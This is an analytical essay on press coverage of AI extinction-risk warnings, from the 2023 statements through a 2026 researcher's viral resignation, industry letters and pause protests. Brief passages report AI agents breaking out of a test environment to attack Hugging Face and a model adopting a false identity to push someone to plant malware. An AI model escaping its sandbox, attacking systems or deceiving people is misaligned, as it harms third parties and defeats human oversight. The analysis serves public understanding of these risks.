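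### Why 22 words travelled further than a letter

In May Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei met President Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris to discuss regulation. Altman also told a Senate subcommittee that if AI went wrong it could "go quite wrong". On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a statement signed by Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Hinton, Bengio and about 350 others. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

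The New York Times also had this story early. It apparently published before the Center did, since Slashdot's *AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* copied a version in which industry leaders were still "planning to warn on Tuesday". In the finished article, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) reported that the Center first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and that it then passed to the big AI companies, where employees added their names.

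The statement was deliberately short. Hendrycks told Roose that he had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that would dilute the message, and he told Fortune that people might object to small details in a longer text. Altman had made a similar objection to the pause letter, saying that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer (2023) observed in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* that the new statement had even less nuance but left out the call for a pause. Without that call, a company's chief executive could sign the statement without agreeing to do anything.

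Those signatures made the statement news because people expect warnings about a product to come from campaign groups, not from the company that sells it. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for leaders who had voiced their fears only in private, and said it disproved the belief that there were just "a handful of doomers". People outside the industry also signed, including the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. When Meyer asked McKibben whether he was drawing attention away from the climate, he answered that the world had ignored climate warnings 35 years earlier and he hoped it would act in time on at least one danger.

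The statement's short length also helped reporters. The New York Times, CNN, Fortune and Popular Science could all print it in full, whereas they had to quote the March letter selectively. A few hundred known names were also easier to check than thousands of strangers. A commenter who had signed the March letter made that point under the forum post *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*, and added that a simple statement would keep discussion on the subject. Editors could see from the comparison with nuclear war how large the danger was supposed to be, without anyone explaining the mechanism. Roose noted that researchers "sometimes stop short of explaining how that would happen".

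Some news outlets overstated the short statement, which did not claim that extinction was likely. The Associated Press headline *Artificial intelligence threatens extinction, experts say in new warning* (2023) left out the word "risk", which made the warning sound more certain. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* said that AI's leading minds had proclaimed an "extinction crisis", in quotation marks, though the statement does not contain the word "crisis".

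The critics from March got less room in Roose's article, which broke the news. He gave sceptics one paragraph and named none of them. He wrote that they thought AI too immature to threaten humanity and worried more about biased and incorrect responses. This weakened DAIR's argument by reducing a complaint about corporate power to one about faulty products. Popular Science interviewed Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, who called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", and it quoted the March reply, which DAIR had circulated again. Meyer quoted a tweet by Bender that people should worry about corporations, "not abt Skynet", the computer in the *Terminator* films. Meyer also suspected that executives liked the statement because it made their technology sound powerful while leaving their options open.

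The statement may not have received more coverage than the letter. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, introduced it as "yet another warning". CNN's media newsletter complained that news organisations had treated it as "just another headline", and that some major ones had no article about it on their homepages. It compared this with the first weeks of the Covid pandemic, when newsrooms reported the virus without urgency. The newsletter didn't name or count the outlets, and homepages change through the day, so this is the impression of one observer who wanted more coverage. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that extinction dominated the news that week. The statement went further than the letter mainly in who was willing to sign and repeat it. Ursula von der Leyen was able to quote its warning to the European Parliament that September without committing herself to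 a pause.

### From Bletchley to Paris

No company paused development. MIT Technology Review published *What's changed since the "pause AI" letter six months ago?* (2023) that September. Tegmark, who had not expected the letter to stop executives, told The Guardian (2023) that competition had locked them into a "race to the bottom". By then the British government was preparing an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

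On 1 November, the government published the main news from the Bletchley summit, a declaration by 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not mention extinction. Much of the press coverage focused on the guest list, especially Musk, whom Prime Minister Rishi Sunak interviewed in front of an audience on the evening of 2 November. More than 100 unions, campaign groups and experts had complained before the summit that it excluded the people AI already affected. Kamala Harris made a similar point in London that week, asking whether an old man's loss of health insurance because of a faulty algorithm was not "existential for him".

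In 2024, the stories were mostly about institutions. In May, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future superintelligent systems, resigned within hours of each other. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Reporters then discovered that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to promise not to criticise it or risk losing their shares, and coverage focused on employment contracts as much as on the danger. That summer, California's bill SB 1047 divided people in unexpected ways. Musk supported it, while OpenAI and the senior Democrat Nancy Pelosi opposed it. When Governor Newsom vetoed it in September, he objected that it selected models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. Political reporters could cover all this as a contest over regulation without taking a position on the risk of extinction.

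By February 2025, fifteen months after the Bletchley summit, political leaders no longer gained much by talking about catastrophe. When governments met in Paris that month, the French hosts called the event an "Action Summit", whereas the British had called theirs a "Safety" summit. The American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain both declined to sign the final declaration, and within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

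### A forecast, a book and a restricted model

Writers outside government kept the subject in the news. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI the year before, published *AI 2027* with four co-authors. It describes, almost month by month, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and, in one of two endings, wipe out humanity. Roose wrote about it in the New York Times on the day it appeared, and Vance soon said he had read it. Unlike the 2023 statement, it gave a sequence of events showing how extinction might happen. Its precision was also a weakness, because readers could mistake the dated scenario for a prediction with evidence behind every step.

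That September Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title includes the condition that Doocy had left out. The book reached the bestseller lists. Some reviewers called it a warning that everyone should read, while others found it overwrought and unconvincing. Its central claim had drawn laughter in a briefing room, but newspapers were now assigning critics to assess it. In October the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence.

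In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Unlike with the open letters, journalists could report what a company had done with a product as well as what its chief executive feared, and banks and governments already understood hacking. Anthropic also stood to gain if people thought its model was too powerful to sell, so reporters had reason to look for independent tests. Hacking is a far less serious harm than extinction, and coverage of it does not necessarily show interest in extinction risk.

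It is hard to say whether press attention fell between Bletchley and 2026. Official enthusiasm plainly did, as the contrast between the two summits shows, but resignations, a disputed bill, a widely read forecast and a bestselling book all made news during that period. A list of events can't show how much coverage each one received. Nerlich's search of British newspapers doesn't help, because it ended in June 2023 and its search phrase would miss many of the stories about SB 1047 or Mythos Preview anyway. A monthly count that used a wider set of terms and compared the result with all reporting on AI would show any drop in coverage.

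## Why did the story return in force in the second half of 2026?

Two warnings from inside the AI industry made news in the second half of 2026. In late July more than 1,100 employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter about losing control of AI development. On 8 September one researcher resigned from Anthropic and posted a seven-message thread on X. Within a week executives, members of Congress and the president had joined the argument he started. The letter had far more people behind it, some of them much more senior than the researcher, and the support of two of the companies, so it is not obvious why the thread drew the bigger reaction.

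### An attack and a letter in July

In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On a podcast of 28 July, Altman called it the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally" and said he was "a little surprised that more people" did not react as he had. The Straits Times reported his remarks in *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*, a story from the news agency AFP.

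The employees published their letter the same day. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists signatories including Amodei, two of Anthropic's co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the letter. Altman did not sign, but he said on the podcast that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare. Much of what these executives said in September, including the word "pace", was already public in July.

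Stan told readers of The Next Web that the letter was not a call to stop. In the advertising trade press, MediaPost's *AI Innovators Call For Slowdown, Could Stifle Ad Industry* (2026) described the employees as urging the government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up, but the employees had asked only for the means to slow it later.

AFP's opening sentence was also inexact. AFP reported that the signatories had asked for help to slow the release of advanced models, but their letter was about the pace of development. The next sentence quoted the actual request. However, The Straits Times ran the article below a summary, marked "AI generated", that wrongly described the experts as urging the government to slow AI development.

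### Coxon's thread and his colleagues' replies

Jacob Coxon was a 27-year-old British mathematician who joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in 2026. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from huge quantities of text, images and code. *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal profile carried by Hindustan Times, reported that he had read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school but was not known at work as a safety campaigner. On the day he resigned, he told the Journal in an exclusive interview, republished by To Vima, that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already".

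In the thread, Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In his most quoted sentence, he said that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He added that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but expressed fear in private. Reporters could check these claims about his colleagues' opinions by asking the people who build AI, whereas they had no way to check a forecast of extinction.

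Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed the claim within minutes and put the risk of extinction over the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reported that he also said current models do not threaten extinction.

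Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, also confirmed parts of Coxon's account, according to Fortune (2026). *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Joe Benton, who called the account "broadly accurate", as an Anthropic safety researcher. The Hindustan Times profile shows, however, that Benton had left the company in late August and had once been in the same mathematics Olympiad team as Coxon. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, went further than any of them and put the risk at 70 per cent without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

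These replies are good evidence that some people who build AI hold the belief Coxon described, but much weaker evidence that the belief is correct, because each percentage is a personal judgement. Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'* quoted Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, saying that asking Coxon about extinction was "like asking your AC guy about climate change". Delangue, whose company the agents had attacked in July, later offered to help with Amodei's proposals.

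Axios' *Scoop* (2026) examined Coxon's motives. He had left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, and said he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still held shares in OpenAI, but accusing that company of gambling with people's lives was unlikely to raise their value. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared what the pressure to race would lead it to do. Someone who read only the thread's blunter accusation, "Neither company is acting responsibly", would probably have assumed he had witnessed misconduct.

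### How many people saw it?

The size of the thread's audience soon became part of the story. On 9 September, PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) reported more than 70 million views and Axios reported more than 115 million, probably because they checked the count at different hours. The next afternoon, Forlini (2026) reported more than 150 million in Fortune. By 13 September the count was 169 million, according to *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a software blog by paddo (2026). Later in the month, The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reported over 172 million, which means nearly nine-tenths of those views had come within two days.

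According to X's *About view counts*, a post gains a view whenever a logged-in user sees it, whether on their home page, in search results or on somebody's profile. A person who looks at it on a computer and again on a phone adds two views, and authors add to the total by looking at their own posts. The page mentions no minimum time on the screen, so a view does not show that anybody read the post. The count therefore probably overstates how many people read the thread on X, but it leaves out those who came across its message elsewhere, such as in a news article that embedded the post or from a presenter who read it out.

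Journalists often ignored the difference between a post's views and the number of people who saw it. Huamani (2026) wrote in the Associated Press story *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts had "reached more than 100 million people overnight". Lichtenberg wrote of more than 100 million accounts "telling us" that the public was ready to discuss an AI apocalypse. Lichtenberg was treating seeing a post as agreeing with it, but some of those users had surely stopped only to disagree.

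The view count is more useful for comparing posts on the same site. Lichtenberg found that Jan Leike's resignation post of May 2024, about OpenAI and its "shiny products", had drawn 6.1 million views. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team, and his post warning that "the world is in peril" drew about 1 million views in 48 hours. Coxon's thread drew more than 100 times as many as Sharma's post in about the same time. X may have changed how it recommends posts since 2024, but only an enormous change between February and September could explain the gap between those two.

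### The same resignation in different outlets

The Associated Press, which wrote for hundreds of newspapers and websites with different readers, published the most reserved version. Huamani wrote that "some working on AI development" believed AI could "threaten human life" by the end of the decade, where Coxon had written "the people building AI" and "kill us all". The story placed Coxon in a line of earlier critics and mentioned the summer's break-ins, the race with China and the companies' plans to sell shares. It left out Hubinger's reply, which was by then most of a day old but arguably the newest part of the story. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) put the insiders' agreement in its headline.

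The trade press was faster. The Next Web published Stanciuc (2026), *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, shortly after midnight in San Francisco, and the article's summary already included Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet. That admission may have mattered more to people in the industry than the prediction about the end of the decade, because it came from the person at Anthropic responsible for the problem.

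Business writers wanted to know what followed from the warning. Forlini complained that Coxon failed to answer "the most essential question", which was what people should do about it. This was only partly fair, since Coxon wanted governments to coordinate and International Business Times quoted him suggesting "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He had much less to offer readers who run neither a government nor an AI company. *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'*, a headline in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, credited Coxon's tweet with postponing a trillion-dollar share offering, though the article acknowledged that OpenAI might have planned the delay anyway.

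A television channel's politics made less difference to its coverage than one might expect. Fox News, whose audience is mostly conservative, and CNN, whose audience is more liberal, both interviewed Coxon on 9 September and took him seriously. Shea (2026), in *Researcher who departed AI role over fears of racing into extinction*, reported the Fox interview under a headline saying that people were "begging" for regulation, which is not a typical Fox theme. The presenter, Bret Baier, asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties, and he replied "Not at all", though conservative critics, including Townhall in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), suspected coordination. Fox then released a longer conversation between the two men, which Markey (2026), in *One on One*, introduced as a warning about an "existential threat to humanity".

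On CNN, Coxon told Anderson Cooper that "right now there's no risk of extinction", because today's models cannot outsmart people well enough to cause it. The celebrity news site TMZ made this the main point of *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026), summarising him as saying that nobody had to worry about AI wiping out the world "... yet". The summary was flippant, but it distinguished present systems from future ones, which many of the more serious headlines did not.

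Business Today's headline went wrong in the other direction. It took the words "strong chance that we could all die" from Coxon's interview with Laura Kuenssberg of the BBC but left out the condition that began his sentence, "if we don't slow down". Peter Doocy had shortened Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim in a similar way at the White House in 2023. In both cases, the omitted words implied that people could do something.

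PBS News Hour spent seven minutes on the resignation, long enough to explain the argument. The presenter Geoff Bennett asked Amrith Ramkumar, a Wall Street Journal reporter who had interviewed Coxon, to confirm that nobody was talking about a chatbot out to kill people. Ramkumar explained the argument that self-improving systems could lead to a loss of control, and stressed that researchers did not necessarily think this outcome likely. Bennett appeared to credit Coxon with an estimate of roughly 10 per cent, which was actually Hubinger's minimum estimate. He ended by teasing Ramkumar for delivering "all this doom and gloom with a smile", and they laughed. This joke came after the explanation, whereas in 2023 people in the White House briefing room had laughed instead of discussing the claim.

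Coxon supplied some of the colourful language himself. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough"* quoted him saying that AI development "doesn't look that different" from *The Terminator*, a comparison that AI researchers had long blamed on journalists. The Information's headline was *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*. Coxon told Axios that the word "doom" was "kind of silly", but told the Wall Street Journal that if a doomer is someone who thinks we will die unless we change course, "I'm definitely a doomer".

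### Amodei's essay and the politicians' replies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. The blogger paddo quoted him as saying of Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and concluded that the two men had always agreed on the facts and differed only on whether to keep building. For reporters, the essay turned a resignation into a policy story because it offered a plan that other executives could accept or reject. Altman and Musk quickly accepted it, and The Week quoted Altman's reply, "We need to pace the frontier". Altman had said nearly the same on the podcast in July, but this time he was answering a rival's public proposal.

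President Trump called the warnings "a hoax". In a post printed in RadarOnline's *'This Is More Sobering Than I Imagined'* (2026), he compared the people making them to those who had predicted death from global warming within 12 years. He also argued that "whoever wins with AI wins", and that the only control the country needed was a strong and smart president, which it already had. Vice President JD Vance left open the possibility of danger and held the companies responsible for dealing with it, telling them, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." Neither man wanted new regulation, so a headline about the White House rejecting the call was accurate but left out their disagreement about the danger.

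Support in Congress for regulating AI crossed party lines. The Week reported that House Democrats wanted to cancel a recess to pass AI laws, and that the Republican senator John Kennedy proposed requiring a "kill switch" in AI models. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that industries could regulate themselves and that hasty rules would make the United States lose the race to China. Lichtenberg noted that Senator Ted Cruz, another Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours of the thread. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on legislation to pause development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. China, whose cooperation any treaty would need, dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering", according to the Hindustan Times profile.

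Lichtenberg thought this political response was faster and more bipartisan than any response to earlier warnings. He may be right about the speed, but his list of them leaves out the two open letters of 2023. American and European politicians had already discussed the idea that year, but it was newer for an American president to attack it and for his vice-president to tell the companies to stop if they believed it.

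The Financial Times and the American conservative magazine National Review reacted in opposite ways to the executives' agreement. In the extracts that The Week printed, the Financial Times wanted it to "become a watershed moment", arguing that the world should listen when such fierce competitors say it is time to back off. National Review wrote "Color us skeptical". It accepted that the executives might know of troubling developments they had not revealed, but distrusted market leaders who ask for regulation, because rules could protect their position as if they ran public utilities. It also feared that China would pull ahead.

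Each argument depends on how much a slowdown would hurt the companies asking for it. Their support would suggest sincerity if they stood to lose a great deal, but would be suspect if the slowdown mainly held back smaller rivals. Amodei's essay and Altman's short reply could not settle this, because neither man had yet given up much. A binding agreement that reduced the leading companies' advantage would be better evidence for the Financial Times's argument, while one that spared them and burdened newcomers would support National Review's.

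### Why September and not July?

Commentators suggested several reasons for the scale of the reaction. Some of these supposed causes were already present at the time of the July letter, so the letter is a rough test of them.

AI systems had by now done some of the things that campaigners had warned about. Ramkumar thought the hacking incidents helped Coxon's warning get attention. Billy Perrigo wrote in Time, in a passage The Week quoted, that the warning came at the end of a summer that had shown how frighteningly capable AI had become. He mentioned an Anthropic model that took on a false identity during a British government agency's test and tried to persuade someone to put malware into open-source software. In 2023 reporters had only hypothetical examples. But the attack on Hugging Face had been public for about seven weeks when Coxon resigned, and in July Altman had been puzzled that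 so few people shared his alarm. The incidents help explain why people believed Coxon, but not why the biggest reaction came in September.

Support from serving staff also made a difference. Ramkumar pointed out that Coxon's colleagues could easily have distanced themselves from him, but one of Anthropic's top scientists had backed him instead. However, more than 1,100 insiders, including Hubinger's own chief executive, had already signed the July letter. That letter was milder, in wording that people with very different views, and two companies, could accept. Coxon wrote "kill us all", and Hubinger added a number. Leike had been more senior than Coxon, but his best-known line was about products. Insiders probably drew so much attention in September because they were also unusually blunt, although Geoffrey Hinton had been blunt in 2023 without setting off anything as sudden.

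Another factor was the way posts spread on X. Coxon barely had an online following, so other users must have supplied nearly all of his audience, and the Hindustan Times profile reported that a network of AI safety researchers quickly amplified him. Lichtenberg cited the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who described an "availability cascade", in which people hear a claim repeatedly, find it more plausible because it is familiar, and repeat it themselves. Belief can therefore grow without any new evidence. In a related process, an information cascade, people copy others instead of relying on their own judgement, because visible agreement among so many people seems a better guide. Chance can start either process, for example if a few popular accounts happen to notice an early post.

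A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, as Lichtenberg stressed. That makes the theory hard to test here. It fits the contrast between Coxon and Sharma very well, but it would fit almost any pair of posts if only one became famous. The theory also explains the thread's reach on X better than what happened elsewhere, because editors at the Associated Press and producers at CNN choose stories deliberately. Still, a nine-figure view count, even a misunderstood one, gives them a strong reason to cover a story.

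Lichtenberg also suggested that hostility to data centres had prepared the public. When Hinton left Google in 2023, few people had heard of a dispute over a data centre. By the summer of 2026 the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, were moving to pause or restrict construction. People who already resented AI companies may well have been readier to think the worst of them. But opposition to a building that raises electricity bills differs from fear of extinction. The hostility was also as strong in July as in September so, like the incidents, it explains why the public was receptive better than it explains why the story returned when it did.

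The companies' own timetables may also have contributed. AFP reported that OpenAI began rolling out its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, five days before the thread, so technology reporters were already writing about what the newest systems could do. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Globes reported estimates that Anthropic might raise up to $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion. People who suspect that talk of extinction is a way to advertise powerful products may see this timing as support for their view.

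If the alarm was meant to help the two companies sell shares, it had the opposite effect on OpenAI. Altman told Fortune that it would be inadvisable for OpenAI to go public in 2026, and Globes reported that the main reason he gave was growing concern about AI safety. Anthropic continued with its plans to go public. The launch of Astra is harder to rule out as a cause of the press attention, but AI companies release new models so often that almost any warning in 2026 would have closely followed a launch.

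None of these explanations works well alone. The incidents and the data-centre disputes probably made people more willing to listen, while Coxon's language and Hubinger's quick reply gave them something simple to repeat. It is unclear how much luck contributed, but the same warning a month earlier or later might have had no more effect than Sharma's.

### How long did attention last?

The thread had nearly stopped spreading by the first weekend, and its count rose by only about 3 million from 13 September to later in the month. News coverage lasted longer because new events kept renewing it. On 16 September the Associated Press examined the industry's divisions over a slowdown and observed that old fears had recently "found new life", in a story carried by the Winnipeg Free Press. On 17 September OpenAI announced six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models, and PBS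 News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) accompanied an interview with Coxon. By that day Free Press Journal had also reported that two Google DeepMind researchers had quit with a similar warning. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* called him "a household name in tech circles".

Fox kept covering the subject after the president dismissed it. On 19 September FOX News Radio's *Extra* (2026) featured Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of technology companies, on "AI's Threat to Humanity". The audience continued to broaden in October, when Coxon appeared on Jon Stewart's satirical programme *The Daily Show*. Guests on that show don't need to be in that day's news, so the invitation suggests that the producers expected viewers to remember him, or at least to care about his subject.

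The evidence for the last weeks of the year is thinner. In November Amodei published his second essay on the subject, which rejected a pause. The essay shows that people in the industry were still arguing over how to slow AI, but not that the public was paying attention. Individual interviews and articles are also a poor measure of the volume of coverage, since Coxon could have remained a familiar guest while the number of stories about extinction fell sharply.

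The July letter seems to have made little lasting impression. RadarOnline reported that Stewart, after telling Coxon that he was "dumbstruck", asked how many people in the industry had come forward about the dangers. "Ten of you? Fifteen?" he said. Few had resigned over the dangers, but more than 1,100 had signed the letter's public warning ten weeks earlier.

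## How do pause campaigns win coverage, and what has it brought them?

Coxon got into the news by resigning from a company that reporters already covered. Most campaigners have no such job to give up, so they offer editors something else, such as a duke's signature, a march past well-known offices or a person refusing food. All of these have produced stories, but the stories have often left out or changed what the campaigners were asking for.

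### Famous names, polls and videos

When the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, it put the signatories at the top of its press release. They included the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, the former Obama adviser Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the actor Stephen Fry. Prince Harry also signed, and news outlets featured him prominently. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named him before Hinton, and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) ran pictures of him, the rapper will.i.am and Bannon.

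Musk's signature in 2023 made people suspect a commercial motive. Prince Harry doesn't compete with AI companies, but he isn't an authority on AI either. Signatures from political opponents such as Bannon and Rice are slightly better evidence, because they suggest that the worry crosses party lines, though it could still be mistaken.

The demand was one sentence long, and press coverage kept most of it. Bloomberg quoted the condition that there should first be "broad scientific consensus" about safety. Semafor described a ban on research that "could lead to" superintelligence, which is broader than a ban on developing it because much ordinary AI research might lead there. The list of signatories grew from more than 800 names to almost 65,000 within weeks, according to the institute's newsletter by Akhil.

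The institute released a poll with the statement and mentioned the poll in the headline of its press release. Briefly's *AI experts push to pause superintelligence*, a news digest, reported that 64 per cent of the 2,000 American adults polled wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI. The statement's demand was different, so the figure is weak evidence of support for it. For another poll, described in the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), pollsters showed 1,004 likely voters pairs of opposing statements. More than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI. Results like this depend heavily on how attractive the sponsor made the other statement in each pair, and few people would choose to be against human oversight. Polls are still useful to a campaign because reporters can use them to present its demand as public opinion.

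Campaigners can also reach people without going through reporters. In *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, Hardin (2026) announced that the institute might spend up to $8 million on a campaign called Protect What's Human, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Sharing other people's online videos costs less than making them. PauseAI's newsletter *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* recommended videos about superintelligence by the popular YouTube presenter Hank Green, another channel's video about the statement, and podcast interviews with Eliezer Yudkowsky and PauseAI's own communications director. It also praised an article in TIME by Andrea Miotti of ControlAI calling for a global movement against superintelligence. ControlAI's lobbying offers little to photograph, but the article let the group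 set out its argument in full.

### From two protesters to a march through London

Two people attended PauseAI's first British protest, held outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. They were Alistair Stewart, who organised it, and Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK and who described the protest to Foot (2026) for *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*.

That October, PauseAI and its partners planned demonstrations at seven locations in six countries. In their appeal for volunteers, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, the organisers told members of the effective altruism movement, many of whom were used to donating money or doing research, that neither could replace turning up in person. They argued that people instinctively understand a crowd as an expression of concern.

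The protests grew slowly. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!' A nascent AI protest coalition* reports that a PauseAI protest in London in the summer of 2025 attracted a few dozen people. The march it covers, on 28 February 2026, was much larger. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a British group only a few months old. Its founders were Frieda Lurken, who had helped to start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, who had worked as a story editor in film. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public would make legally binding decisions about how companies develop AI. An assembly might well vote for a pause, but it could also reject one.

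Transformer put the peak crowd at about 300. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion meeting after the march. Both figures could be right, since people come and go. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), one of the group's volunteers remembered walking with "thousands of other people", which no other account supports. Even thousands would be modest for a London demonstration.

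The marchers walked from OpenAI's offices past those of Meta and Google, with many different complaints. PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction. Outside Meta, the host asked the crowd whether it trusted technology companies to protect jobs, data and children. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a legal case against Apple over its App Store prices, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Three authors and illustrators of picture books brought a flag reading "AI is the thief of everything". Many others mentioned data centres and their water use. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon over military uses of AI had dominated that week's technology news, but the marchers Transformer asked had not been following it, so the organisers had evidently reached people who do not read about AI companies every day.

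PauseAI's quieter work gets less attention. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a weekend at which volunteers and Brando Benifei, one of the main drafters of the European Union's AI Act, discussed how the Act might cover systems that companies use only internally. Several volunteers later met their own members of the European Parliament. In Washington, PauseAI US combined a rally outside the Capitol on 13 April with meetings between volunteers from 18 states and their representatives. In *A future worth fighting for*, De Simone, who spoke at the rally, puts attendance at close to 100.

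### Does the demand reach the reader?

Communication researchers call the usual way of covering demonstrations the protest paradigm. Joseph Chan and Chin-Chuan Lee described it in a 1984 study of the Hong Kong press, and Douglas McLeod and James Hertog later found it in American reports of anarchist protests in Minneapolis. Reporters who follow this pattern concentrate on costumes, chants and clashes with the police, rely on officials to explain the protest, and leave out most of what the protesters want. They do this partly because a camera crew can film a costume in a minute, while a treaty takes longer to explain. How closely coverage follows the pattern varies with the cause and the outlet.

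The march in San Francisco on 11 July 2026 is a good test because its lead organiser had one precise demand. Stop the AI Race, a group run by former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, wanted the head of every major AI company to promise publicly to pause frontier development if every other major laboratory in the world credibly did the same.

Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) printed this demand in full in its second paragraph, but then left out the condition and said the protesters wanted companies to "restrict all new AI model training". The headline linked the march to a surge in layoffs. The article called the marchers "AI-hating" and listed nine of their placards, including "Stop slop".

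Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* began with a vaguer demand, that AI should halt "at its current level". Its last paragraph was more specific, explaining that the group sought an international agreement that would include China, leave existing systems in use and move researchers to narrower applications and safety work. The first half of the article mentioned that people filmed the march from their balconies but gave none of these details.

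The German left-wing site rf-news named six of the groups involved in the San Francisco march and reported the marchers' fears about jobs. It added that the police had closed streets for them, whereas earlier protests at OpenAI had led to arrests. It did not mention a conditional pause.

The researchers' finding therefore fits one report well, the Hindustan Times report partly and the Financial Express report poorly. Three articles are a very small sample, and they are not fully independent because both Indian outlets drew on the San Francisco Chronicle.

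Coverage of a smaller march on 17 September varied even more. In *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, Torrez (2026) summarised it for the local station KTVU as people expressing "their disapproval of artificial intelligence", which doesn't distinguish opposing AI from wanting limits on it. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported that they wanted a pause until there were stronger safeguards and international rules, as well as a global treaty and a state of emergency declared by the city. That report was only a few paragraphs long, so lack of space doesn't explain the difference. The conservative site HotAir headlined its piece *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Welborn, 2026).

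### Hunger strikes, blockades and violence

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and Trazzi began one outside Google DeepMind's in London. A hunger strike suits news reporting because one person can stage it and the danger to that person grows every day. But reporters who cover it may encourage others to take the same risk. In July 2026 Financial Express gave Trazzi's strike only one sentence, describing it as how he first gained attention.

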